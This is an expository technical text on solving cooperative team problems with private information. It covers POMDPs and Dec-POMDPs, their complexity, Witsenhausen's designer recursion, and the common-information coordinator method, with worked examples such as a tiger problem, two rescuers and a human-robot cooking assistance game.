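# Solving team problems with private information through a coordinator: common information, occupancy states and assistance games

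## Teams that share a payoff but not their information

In a team problem, several members share one payoff but have different information. No member gains by misleading another, and all of them can agree on a plan before they start. The problem is hard because each must then act on information the others don't have. Economists studied such problems first. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) took a particularly simple form of organisation as a first step towards analysing organisations scientifically. Control engineers later studied systems that several controllers steer over time. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives an example in which two devices transmit over one channel. Neither device can see whether a packet is waiting in the other's buffer, and if both transmit in the same time slot, neither packet gets through.

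*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. At every time step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the human wanted and 0 otherwise. This is an assistance game, a team problem in which only the human knows the goal and the robot must infer it from the human's actions.

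Common information is what every member knows at a given time and will still know later. In the kitchen, it consists of the ingredients prepared so far and everything both cooks have done. Private information is whatever else a member knows. The human's private information is the recipe, and the robot has none. In a team whose members learn what the others saw after a delay of three steps, the last three steps' observations are private and everything older is common. If the members never share anything, their common information is little more than their knowledge of how the problem works.

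A decision rule is a function from a member's private information to an action at one time step. "Bread if I want a sandwich, tomatoes if I want soup" is a decision rule for the human. A policy (control theorists say strategy) gives an action at every time step for everything the member might have seen by then. Once the common information at a time step is fixed, the human's policy at that step reduces to a decision rule.

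### One decision maker and a hidden state

Suppose first that the human cooks by habit, choosing each ingredient from the desired recipe and the quantities already prepared, with no thought for the robot. The robot is then the only decision maker, and the human is part of its surroundings. What the robot faces is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: one agent acts on a hidden state that it knows only through observations. A POMDP consists of

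- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations,
- the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$,
- the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$,
- the reward $R(s,a)$.

The agent cannot condition its action on the state, so it keeps a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the states. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

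$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A two-state example from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, shows the update at work. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door pays 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. A tiger on the left that also sounds as if it were there had probability $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$. A tiger on the right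 that sounds as if it were on the left had probability $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

$$\frac{0.425}{0.425 + 0.075} = 0.85.$$

A second growl from the left raises the belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97, whereas one from the right would return it to 0.5.

The agent can forget the growls and keep only the number, because once it has the current belief, further detail about past actions and observations improves neither its prediction of the state nor its expected reward. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new problem. In this problem the agent sees the state perfectly, Bayes' rule determines how the state changes, and the reward for an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ under the belief. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The standard method for solving it is dynamic programming, which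 finds the best last action for every state and then works backwards. The drawback is that the new problem has a continuum of states, since each state is a probability distribution over the original finite set.

What rescues the method is the shape of the value function. Fix a plan, meaning a first action together with a further plan for each observation that might follow. The plan has some expected total reward in each hidden state, and the list of these numbers is its alpha-vector, $\alpha$. Its value at belief $b$ is the weighted average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. With one decision left in the tiger problem, and $b$ the probability that the tiger is on the left, there are three plans:

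- open the left door, worth $10 - 110b$,
- listen, worth $-1$ whatever the belief,
- open the right door, worth $110b - 100$.

The best achievable value at each point is the highest of the three lines. The lines cross at $b = 0.10$ and $b = 0.90$, so an agent that has heard one growl should still listen, because its belief is only 0.85. An agent that has heard two growls on the same side should open the other door, for an expected gain of about 6.7.

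The maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex, and the value function has this shape for any finite number of steps. Convexity here means that information is worth something. The value is 10 at either end, where the agent is certain, and $-1$ in the middle, so the planner can weigh the gain from information against the penalty for listening. Piecewise linearity means that a finite set of vectors, often a small one, describes the value over the continuum of beliefs. With two steps to go, the three one-step plans combine into 27 candidates, and Kaelbling and colleagues find that at every belief one of just five of them is optimal.

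### Why a belief about the world is not enough for a team

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POMDP with several agents who share a payoff but receive separate observations. The next state and the reward depend on all the agents' actions. Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and the aim is to find a joint policy that maximizes expected total reward.

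It is not enough for each agent to keep its own belief about the hidden state and act on it as before. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-step problem that shows why. A victim is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Two rescuers must each enter a door, using only a private signal that is correct four times out of five. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, $-10$ if both enter the empty one, and $-20$ if they enter different doors.

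A rescuer whose signal was "left" believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is behind the left door. If the partner always enters the left door, going left is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ and going right is worth $-20$. If the partner always enters the right door, going left is worth $-20$ and going right is worth $-6$, so the rescuer should go right even though the victim is probably on the left. The best action differs between the two cases while the belief about the victim stays at 0.8, so no function from that belief to an action can be right in general.

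In a POMDP, the single agent's history contains everything anyone knows about the hidden state. A rescuer with a partner also needs a belief about what the partner has heard, and must know the rule the partner uses to turn that information into an action. The partner is in the same position, so each agent's beliefs about the other's beliefs also matter, as do beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Garrido-Merchán concludes that in general no finite summary is sufficient for an agent reasoning in this way.

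The kitchen example has the same problem, even though the human there knows everything. Suppose the robot gives each recipe probability 0.5 and then sees the human take bread. If the human's decision rule was to take bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, the robot should now be certain of the sandwich. If the rule was to take bread in either case (both recipes need some), the robot has learned nothing. The robot therefore can't do its Bayes update without knowing the rule, and the human can't choose well between bread and tomatoes without knowing how the robot will interpret the choice. Malik and colleagues point out that the robot's problem is no longer a POMDP once the human stops cooking by habit and starts to plan around the robot's belief.

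### The best joint policy and the best reply

One approach is to optimise the members' policies one at a time. When everyone else's policy is fixed, a member faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the others behave like part of the environment. One can solve this problem for each member in turn until nobody can improve. The resulting policies are person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve the team's payoff by changing only their own policy. They form a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same payoff.

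Every best joint policy is person-by-person optimal, because if one member could do better by changing only their own policy, the whole team's payoff would rise. But a person-by-person optimal policy is not always a best joint policy. The table shows an example with two members who have two actions each, where each entry is the payoff both receive.

| | Second member plays A | Second member plays B |
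|---|---|---|
| First member plays A | 0 | −20 |
| First member plays B | −20 | 10 |

If both play A, either one switching alone lowers the team's payoff from 0 to $-20$, so neither switches, even though they would do better if both played B. The loss can be arbitrarily large, since A with A stays person-by-person optimal even if we replace the 10 by a million. Garrido-Merchán proves the general claim with a table of this form, and Mahajan and Mannan also warn that a person-by-person optimal strategy can do arbitrarily badly against the best one. Most team problems don't guarantee that a person-by-person optimal policy is the best one, but there are exceptions, such as a class of one-shot teams with smooth, strictly convex costs.

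The rescuers can fall into the same trap. If each follows their own signal, they both find the victim with probability 0.64, both enter the empty door with probability 0.04 and split up with probability 0.32, for an expected score of $-0.4$. Neither can raise this score by changing their own rule alone. But if they agree beforehand that both will enter the left door whatever they hear, they score 0 on average, which is the best any pair of decision rules achieves. If the penalty for splitting is 2 instead of 20, following the signals is better, with an expected score of 5.36. A planner who saw both signals and sent both rescuers to the likelier door would get 6.0 in either case. The signals are equally good in both versions, so how close the team can get to 6.0 depends here on the penalty for splitting. Changing one rescuer's rule at a time can miss the best pair of rules, so someone has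 to compare whole pairs to find it.

### How hard the team's problem is

Comparing every pair of policies soon becomes infeasible. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, each agent's policy for $T$ steps needs an action for each of $2^T - 1$ observation histories. Five steps give 31 histories, about two billion policies per agent and more than $10^{18}$ joint policies. At ten steps, the number of joint policies has 616 digits.

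Team problems are hard partly because the members' choices depend on each other, and not only because there are many policies. A single agent in a POMDP also has a vast number of policies, but it can choose its action after each history separately. What it should do after hearing "left, left" does not depend on what it would have done after "right, right". In a team, the right action for one member after one history depends on what the partner does after every history the partner might have had, and each of those actions depends in turn on the first member's choices after other histories.

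Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which dates from 2000. They asked whether some joint policy has expected reward at least $K$ over a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. With two or more agents, this yes-or-no problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, or NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if a computer that guessed a solution could write it down and check it in time exponential in the size of the problem. It is complete for NEXP if, in addition, every other problem in NEXP can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

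Their proof encodes the tiling puzzle of covering an $n \times n$ board with square tiles, given which types may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. In the Dec-POMDP, chance draws two positions on the board and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. The team receives $-1$ if the agents name different tiles for the same position, tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions, or the wrong type for the corner, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent knows which position the other was shown, so they can avoid the penalty on every draw only if their policies encode the same complete and correct tiling. An expected reward of 0 is therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Since $n$ takes only about $\log n$ digits to write down, the board is exponentially larger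 than the description of the problem.

The corresponding question for an MDP is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in their size. For a POMDP it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Known exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that they must. Dec-POMDPs provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and NEXP are different classes. If NEXP is also larger than deterministic exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, then even exponential time is not enough, and the worst case is probably doubly exponential. In a longer paper under the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that the problem is still NEXP-complete for two agents whose combined observations reveal the state completely.

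Bernstein and colleagues took their theorem as evidence that a Dec-POMDP can't easily be converted into a POMDP and solved by established techniques, and as a reason to look for quite different methods. An exact conversion is still possible if it is allowed to take a lot of computation. Team problems lend themselves to one because, as Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues observe in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, planning can happen centrally and in advance even when the agents must act separately. A single planner could choose a decision rule for each member to apply to what they privately know, and would never need to see that private information. Can the team's problem be replaced by this planner's problem, and how much computation would that take?

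## Witsenhausen's planner who observes nothing

In 1973 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that the problem of any team whose members act in an order fixed beforehand can be restated as a problem for a single planner. This planner, the designer, observes nothing during play and chooses every decision rule from the model alone. The conversion is exact and gives teams a form of dynamic programming. It may not reduce computation, though, and in bad cases it amounts to an orderly search through every joint policy.

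### Inputs, decisions and what each decision may depend on

Witsenhausen described teams with what he called the intrinsic model. It leaves out states and time steps and keeps only chance, decisions and information. As Yüksel (2020), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, sets it out for teams with a fixed order, the model consists of

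- the uncertain inputs $\omega$, drawn from a known distribution $P$, which cover everything that chance contributes: the starting state, later disturbances and the errors in every observation,
- $N$ decisions $u_1, \dots, u_N$, taken in that order,
- an observation $y_t = \eta_t(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$ for each decision, which may depend on the inputs and on earlier decisions,
- a cost $c(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_N)$.

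Member $t$ has a decision rule $\gamma_t$ and takes the action $u_t = \gamma_t(y_t)$. The team wants the expected cost to be as small as possible. (Control theorists usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only changes the sign.)

The hidden state of a Dec-POMDP needs no separate entry, because $\omega$ and the decisions so far determine it. Each decision belongs to a separate team member, even if one person makes several, so a human and a robot who cook for three time steps form a team of six. The three members representing the human all remember the recipe because each one's observation includes it. When the human and robot act at the same time, either can come first in the order, as long as the second one's observation leaves out what the first one did.

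The fixed order keeps the rules consistent. If two members could each see the other's action, and one always copied it while the other always did the opposite, no pair of actions would satisfy both rules. In a sequential team, where information depends only on chance and on earlier decisions, the rules determine exactly one outcome for each $\omega$.

Witsenhausen sorted teams by their information structure, meaning the pattern of who knows what when they act.

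| Information structure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No decision affects what anyone observes | The two rescuers with their private signals |
| Classical | Each member knows everything that earlier members knew | The single agent listening for the tiger |
| Partially nested | A member whose observation depends on an earlier decision also knows what the person who took it knew | Two supervisors who each know all that their own assistant knew and see nothing of the other pair |
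| Nonclassical | None of the above | The kitchen, where the robot sees what the human does but not the recipe |

The classification also matters for learning. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on how much data an algorithm needs to learn a sequential decision problem, and the bound depends on the problem's information structure.

### Where ordinary dynamic programming fails

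Dynamic programming settles the last decision first, so it only works if the best last action doesn't depend on rules that nobody has chosen yet. In a classical structure it doesn't. The last member knows all the earlier observations and can treat the earlier decisions as known too. Given these, the probability of $\omega$ is

$$\Pr(\omega \mid y_{1:t}, u_{1:t-1}) = \frac{P(\omega)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{\eta_k(\omega,u_{1:k-1})=y_k\}}{\sum_{\omega'}P(\omega')\prod_{k=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{\eta_k(\omega',u_{1:k-1})=y_k\}},$$

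where each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the input would have produced the observation and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule here just strikes out the inputs that don't fit and rescales the rest. The formula contains the earlier decisions but not the rules behind them.

The last member therefore has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the earlier members do. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) calls such a strategy sequentially dominant. Once that strategy is fixed, the second-to-last member also has a dominant strategy, and so on back to the first.

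They use a small example to show how this fails in a nonclassical structure. Let $\omega$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first member sees $\omega$ and chooses $U_1$, which is 0 or 1. The second member sees only $U_1$ and chooses $U_2$, which is 0, 1 or 2. The cost is

$$(\omega + U_1 - U_2)^2,$$

so the second member is trying to name the sum of $\omega$ and $U_1$. If the second member also saw $\omega$, naming the sum would cost nothing whatever the first member did, and this would be a dominant strategy.

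The second member sees only $U_1$ and has to work out $\omega$ from it. This depends on which of four possible rules the first member uses.

| First member's rule | Best reply to seeing 0 | Best reply to seeing 1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1 = \omega$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $U_1 = 1-\omega$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | never happens | 1/2 |
| always 1 | never happens | 1 or 2 | 1/2 |

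Two pairs of strategies have zero cost. In one, the first member plays $\omega$ and the second answers with twice what they see, so both the sum and the answer are $2\omega$. In the other, the first member plays $1-\omega$, so the sum is always 1, and the second always answers 1.

Mixing the two pairs gives a cost of 1. If the first member copies $\omega$ while the second always answers 1, the sum is 0 or 2 and the answer is always off by one. If the first member plays $1-\omega$ while the second doubles, the sum is always 1 and the answer is 0 or 2. No strategy for the second member has zero cost against both rules, because when it sees 0 it would have to answer 0 against $U_1 = \omega$ and 1 against $U_1 = 1-\omega$. The second member's best strategy therefore depends on the first member's, so ordinary dynamic programming fails at its first step.

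### The designer's recursion

Witsenhausen's remedy, known as the standard form, is to solve the last member's problem once for every way the earlier members might have played. The designer picks the rules $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots, \gamma_N$ in turn. Before the designer picks $\gamma_t$, the designer's state is $\pi_t$, the probability distribution of the inputs and the decisions so far, $(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$. The initial state $\pi_1$ is $P$.

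Once the designer has picked $\gamma_t$, each combination $(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$ determines what member $t$ sees and therefore what member $t$ does. All of its probability moves to the longer combination $(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, \gamma_t(y_t))$. If $F_t(\gamma_t)$ stands for this operation, the state evolves by

$$\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\gamma_t)\,\pi_t.$$

The inputs are random but their distribution isn't, so the designer can calculate the whole sequence of states before anyone acts. The dynamic program is

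$$V_{N+1}(\pi) = \sum_{\omega,u_1,\dots,u_N} \pi(\omega,u_1,\dots,u_N)\,c(\omega,u_1,\dots,u_N),$$

$$V_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma_t} V_{t+1}\big(F_t(\gamma_t)\,\pi\big), \qquad t = N, \dots, 1.$$

The first line averages the cost after all the decisions have been made. The second gives the lowest expected cost the team can still reach from the distribution $\pi$. The minimum for the whole problem is $V_1(P)$.

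In the two-person example, if the first member copies $\omega$, the distribution $\pi_2$ puts probability 1/2 on $(\omega, U_1) = (0,0)$ and 1/2 on $(1,1)$. If the first member plays $1-\omega$, it puts 1/2 on $(0,1)$ and 1/2 on $(1,0)$. $V_2$ is 0 for both of these distributions and 1/2 for those produced by the two constant rules. The designer chooses one of the two rules with value 0 together with the second member's best reply to it, so the first member can't follow one rule while the second replies to the other.

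At each step the designer has to choose a function, whereas in ordinary dynamic programming they would choose an action. In the example, the first member should play different actions on seeing $\omega = 0$ and $\omega = 1$, so that the second member can tell the two cases apart. The best action for one observation therefore depends on the action chosen for the other, and the designer has to choose the two together. Nobody has to interpret the last member's action, so for a given $\pi_2$ the designer can choose the replies to 0 and 1 separately.

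The recursion is valid for every sequential team with finitely many inputs, observations and actions. Choosing $N$ rules one after another is the same as choosing a joint policy. The expected cost depends on the rules only through the final distribution, and each distribution depends on earlier rules only through the previous distribution. The designer's own information is trivially classical, since the designer makes no observations that could be forgotten.

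The designer must see nothing because the choice of a rule could otherwise leak information. A designer who saw $\omega$ in the example could give the second member the rule "always 1" or "always 2" depending on its value, and so tell that member something they cannot know. Members who agree on a plan in advance and then separate could not do this. Mahajan and Teneketzis (2009), in *Optimal Performance of Networked Control Systems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, describe the planning as a meeting that the members hold before the system starts. A planner may safely see information that every member has, and Nayyar and Teneketzis use such common knowledge to refine the designer's method.

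### Why the recursion may only restate the search

Suppose every member has $y$ possible observations and $u$ possible actions. There are then $u^y$ rules for each member and $u^{yN}$ joint policies. The designer starts from one known distribution, but each sequence of past rules can lead to a different one. At step $t$ there may be $u^{y(t-1)}$ distributions to deal with and $u^y$ rules to try for each. The total is

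$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} u^{yt},$$

which is the count that Nayyar and Teneketzis give for their own method when the members have no knowledge in common. The last term of this sum already equals the number of joint policies. With three members, four observations and two actions, there are 4,096 joint policies, while the recursion may have to evaluate 4,368 combinations of a distribution and a rule. In the two-person example it evaluates 40 combinations where a direct search compares 36 pairs. Picking the last member's replies separately saves some of this work, but the earlier steps allow no such shortcut in general.

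Nayyar and Teneketzis therefore write that the decomposition "appears to have limited value" in this case. They still think it useful to have a dynamic program for every team, because one can then ask whether the program simplifies for a particular problem. For instance, different past rules may lead to the same distribution, or a shorter summary may be enough to predict future costs. They expect that such simplifications must be found case by case. Occupancy states are one such summary for Dec-POMDPs.

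The standard form is also hard to apply to problems with an infinite horizon. Its state grows with every decision, because $\pi_t$ covers all the decisions so far. It also assigns the entire cost after the last decision, and an infinite-horizon problem has no last decision. Mahajan and Teneketzis therefore needed a different state for the problem they studied, and they found one by combining the designer's view with that of a single member.

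### One member at a time or all at once

The person-by-person method, which improves one member's strategy at a time, can get stuck in the two-person example too. Suppose both members always play 0, for an expected cost of 1/2. If the second member always answers 0, the first can do no better than play 0. If the first always plays 0, the second learns nothing and can't reduce the expected cost below 1/2. This pair of strategies is person-by-person optimal, although two other pairs have an expected cost of 0.

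Whether the search gets stuck here depends on how the second member plans to reply to a 1. When the first member always plays 0, the second never sees a 1, so any planned reply to it is equally good. If the planned reply is 2, the first member can improve by copying $\omega$, and the cost falls to 0. If the planned reply is 0, the search stops at a cost of 1/2.

Yüksel points out that Witsenhausen's theorem for the standard form gives only a necessary condition for optimality. Each rule in an optimal joint policy must minimise the cost when all the other rules are held at their optimal values. The pair that always plays 0 also passes this test, so the theorem does not rule out such traps. A sufficient condition requires working backwards without fixing the earlier rules, as the recursion above does by computing $V_t$ for every distribution that could arise.

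The person-by-person method is more useful for finding the form of an optimal strategy. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes the argument. If one member always has a best reply of a certain form, whatever strategies the others use, the team loses nothing by restricting that member to strategies of that form. The designer's method can then search the smaller set for a joint optimum, which the person-by-person method could not have identified.

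Mahajan and Teneketzis take this approach. In their problem, a sensor with a small memory observes a plant (the system under control) and sends one symbol per time step over a noisy channel. A controller remembers everything it has received and done, and chooses actions that affect the plant. The team needs three rules at each time step: $e$ for encoding the symbol, $m$ for updating the sensor's memory, and $g$ for choosing the controller's action.

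When the sensor's rules are fixed, the controller faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the plant's state and the contents of the sensor's memory. The controller can therefore choose its action using only its belief about this hidden state, without losing performance. This is true for any sensor rules, including the best ones.

The designer's state $\pi$ can now be the joint distribution of the plant's state, the sensor's memory and the controller's belief. Each rule changes this distribution by a known linear operation $Q$. If $\pi' = Q_m Q_e\,\pi$ is the distribution after the sensor has sent its symbol and updated its memory, the recursion becomes

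$$V_t(\pi) = \inf_{e,\,m,\,g}\Big[\rho(\pi', g) + V_{t+1}(Q_g\,\pi')\Big],$$

where $\rho(\pi', g)$ is the expected cost of the current time step. The state now belongs to the same space at every step, which lets the method extend to infinite horizons. It is still an awkward object to compute with. The controller's belief is already a probability distribution, so $\pi$ is partly a distribution over distributions, and $g$ must assign an action to each of a continuum of beliefs.

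### Continuous observations and actions

With finitely many inputs, observations and actions, every sum and minimum in the designer's recursion exists. Witsenhausen noted this and left the continuous case open. In that case, a minimum over infinitely many rules may produce a function too irregular to average, leaving the next step of the recursion undefined. Even if every step is defined, there may be no best joint policy, only an endless sequence of slightly better ones.

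Yüksel deals with the first difficulty by changing the designer's problem. The state is now the distribution of the observations, the decisions so far and $\omega_0$, the part of the inputs on which the cost directly depends. The remaining inputs act only through a probability law for each new observation. The designer may also choose randomised rules, provided that each member's action depends on the rest of the state only through that member's own observation. With these changes, the value function at every step is lower semianalytic. Taking averages or minima in the recursion preserves this property, so the recursion is well-defined for any sequential team whose observations and actions lie in the usual continuous spaces (standard Borel spaces). Yüksel calls the result a universal dynamic program.

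The proviso about randomising matters because, if members' random choices could depend on each other in ways their observations don't allow, the calculated cost might be lower than any real team could reach. Yüksel gives the Clauser–Horne–Shimony–Holt game from quantum physics as an example of this.

To address the second difficulty, Yüksel begins with static teams whose members receive independent observations. An optimal joint policy exists if the cost is continuous in the actions and a mild compactness condition keeps probability from escaping to infinity. The cost doesn't need to be continuous in the observations. A counterexample shows that the requirement of continuity in the actions can't be weakened in general.

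The result extends to many teams in which decisions do affect what others see, by a device that also goes back to Witsenhausen. One replaces each real observation by an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and multiplies the cost by a factor that corrects for the replacement. In the two-person example, let the second member see the result $y$ of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, instead of $U_1$. Let the cost be

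$$2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y = U_1\}\,(\omega + U_1 - U_2)^2.$$

The cost is doubled when the coin agrees with $U_1$ and zero when it disagrees, each of which happens half the time. Every pair of strategies therefore has the same expected cost as before, but the first member's action no longer affects what the second one sees. The dependence between the members is now in the cost instead of in their information.

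An optimal policy can be known to exist without anyone knowing what it is, as a two-person problem that Witsenhausen published in 1968 shows. The first member sees a normally distributed number and can shift it. The second sees the shifted number with noise added and estimates it. The team wants to minimize the sum of $k^2$ times the square of the shift and the squared error of the estimate. Linear rules are optimal for problems of this type when the information is partially nested, but Witsenhausen showed that nonlinear rules can do better here. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly for which values of $k$ and of the number's initial spread this happens, and proved that in all those cases no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is optimal for the first member. Zhu and Başar (2026) note in *A Multistage Extension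 of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that if the second member knew what the first had seen, the team could reduce the sum to zero with linear rules.

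## The coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

Witsenhausen's designer observes nothing during play, but a planner can safely see the information that all members share and use it to adapt the rules as play goes on. Nayyar and colleagues built a general method on this idea. At each time step, their planner, the coordinator, sees this common information and chooses a decision rule for every member. The team's problem then becomes a POMDP with the same optimal cost and the coordinator as its only agent, though the number of rules to choose from can be enormous.

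### One shared observation

The simplest case is a team of two members who act once. Both see an observation $Y^*$, and member $i$ also sees a private observation $Y^i$. The two rescuers are such a team if they both hear the same radio report about where the victim is, in addition to their private signals. The report, the signals and the choice of door all have two possible values.

A rescuer's policy assigns a door to each of the four combinations of report and signal. There are $2^4 = 16$ such policies and $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs of them. A coordinator who hears the report first only has to choose a rule for each rescuer from the private signal to a door. Each rescuer has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. Since there are two possible reports, the coordinator evaluates $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs instead of 256.

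The coordinator can treat the reports separately because the expected cost is a sum with one term for each report:

$$\sum_{c} \Pr(Y^*=c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,l\big(X, \gamma_c^1(Y^1), \gamma_c^2(Y^2)\big) \,\big|\, Y^*=c\,\big].$$

Here $X$ is the victim's position, $l$ is the cost, and $\gamma_c^1$ and $\gamma_c^2$ are the rules chosen after report $c$. These rules appear in no other term, so the best pair for one report doesn't depend on the pair chosen for the other. In general, if there are $R$ pairs of rules and $m$ possible shared observations, a direct search compares $R^m$ joint policies, while the coordinator compares $mR$ pairs.

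Suppose the report is correct seven times out of ten, and the score for splitting up is still $-20$. After a report of "left", two rescuers who follow their private signals still score $-0.4$ on average. If both enter the left door, they average $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$, the highest score any pair of rules achieves. The coordinator therefore sends both to the door named in the report. Without the report, the team could do no better than 0.

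The reduction in computation is larger when the team acts more than once. *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) gives a two-stage example in which each of two members sees one shared and one private binary observation per stage and remembers both. There are $2^{40}$ joint policies, about a trillion. The coordinator starts with the second stage, where it compares 256 pairs of second-stage rules for each of the four combinations of shared observations and each of the 16 pairs of first-stage rules. This takes 16,384 evaluations, and the first stage adds 32 more. The coordinator has to consider every pair of first-stage rules because what the shared observations imply about the private ones can depend on the rules the members followed.

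### Partial history sharing

The method covers teams that share some of their past observations and actions as they go along. Nayyar and colleagues call this partial history sharing. At time $t$ the system is in state $X_t$, and member $i$ has

- a current observation $Y_t^i$, which depends on the state and on independent noise,
- a local memory $M_t^i$ of some of the member's own past observations and actions,
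- access to a shared memory $C_t$, which every member can read.

The member takes an action $U_t^i$ based on all three. The team pays a cost $l(X_t, U_t)$, where $U_t$ lists everyone's actions, and the system moves to a new state that depends on $X_t$, $U_t$ and fresh noise. Each member then copies a part $Z_t^i$ of their local information into the shared memory, and keeps or forgets the rest:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup Z_t, \qquad M_{t+1}^i \subseteq \{M_t^i, Y_t^i, U_t^i\} \setminus Z_t^i.$$

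A protocol fixed in advance determines what members put in the shared memory and what they keep in their local memories. Different protocols produce different kinds of team. The shared memory keeps everything put in it and is the common information. A member's private information is their current observation and local memory.

| Protocol | Common information | A member's private information |
|---|---|---|
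| Delayed sharing | All observations and actions up to $k$ steps ago | The member's own more recent ones |
| Periodic sharing | Everything up to the last exchange | The member's own observations and actions since then |
| Control sharing | All past actions | All the member's own observations |
| No sharing | Nothing | Whatever the member remembers |

Members may also share their information with different delays. A small extension lets everyone see some observation immediately, just as all the rescuers hear the radio report. The kitchen fits the model too, because both cooks see all past actions and the recipe is a part of the state that only the human observes.

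### The coordinator's POMDP

Now imagine that the members no longer make decisions and only apply the rules they receive. The coordinator reads the shared memory at each time step and issues a rule $\gamma_t^i$ to each member, who then takes the action $U_t^i = \gamma_t^i(Y_t^i, M_t^i)$. The coordinator faces a POMDP with the following parts:

- The hidden state is $S_t = (X_t, Y_t, M_t)$, the state of the system together with everyone's private information.
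- The coordinator's action is $\gamma_t = (\gamma_t^1, \dots, \gamma_t^n)$, one decision rule for each of the $n$ members.
- The observation is $Z_t$, whatever the members add to the shared memory after acting.
- The cost is $l(X_t, U_t)$, with $U_t$ computed from the rules and the private information.

In a POMDP, the next state and observation may depend on the past only through the current state and action. The hidden state therefore has to include the members' private information, because the system's state and the members' rules aren't enough to determine what they will do without it. Their actions and the fresh noise then determine the next state, the next private information and the additions to the shared memory.

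The coordinator can therefore replace the whole shared memory by a belief about the hidden state, just as the agent listening for the tiger could forget the individual growls. This is the common-information belief,

$$\pi_t(s) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid C_t, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{t-1}).$$

Let $\zeta(s, \gamma_t)$ be what the members would add to the shared memory if the hidden state were $s$ and they followed the rules $\gamma_t$. When the coordinator sees the actual addition $z_t$, the belief becomes

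$$\pi_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, \gamma_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{\zeta(s,\gamma_t)=z_t\}\,\pi_t(s)}{\sum_s \mathbf{1}\{\zeta(s,\gamma_t)=z_t\}\,\pi_t(s)}.$$

The indicator removes every hidden state in which the members would have shared something else. The denominator rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and the transition probability updates them for the next time step. The rules appear twice in the formula because they determine both what the members share and how the system moves.

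With $V_{T+1} = 0$ after the last step, the dynamic program is

$$V_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma_t} \mathbb{E}\big[\,l(X_t, U_t) + V_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) \,\big|\, \pi_t = \pi\,\big].$$

The value function is piecewise linear, as in any finite POMDP, so POMDP algorithms apply in principle. It is concave rather than convex because the team minimises costs.

The two devices sharing one channel are a small example. In the version that Nayyar and colleagues treat, each device stores at most one packet and keeps it if the two transmissions collide. After each step, both devices observe which of them sent. A device with an empty buffer has nothing to send, so each device has only two useful rules, "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent".

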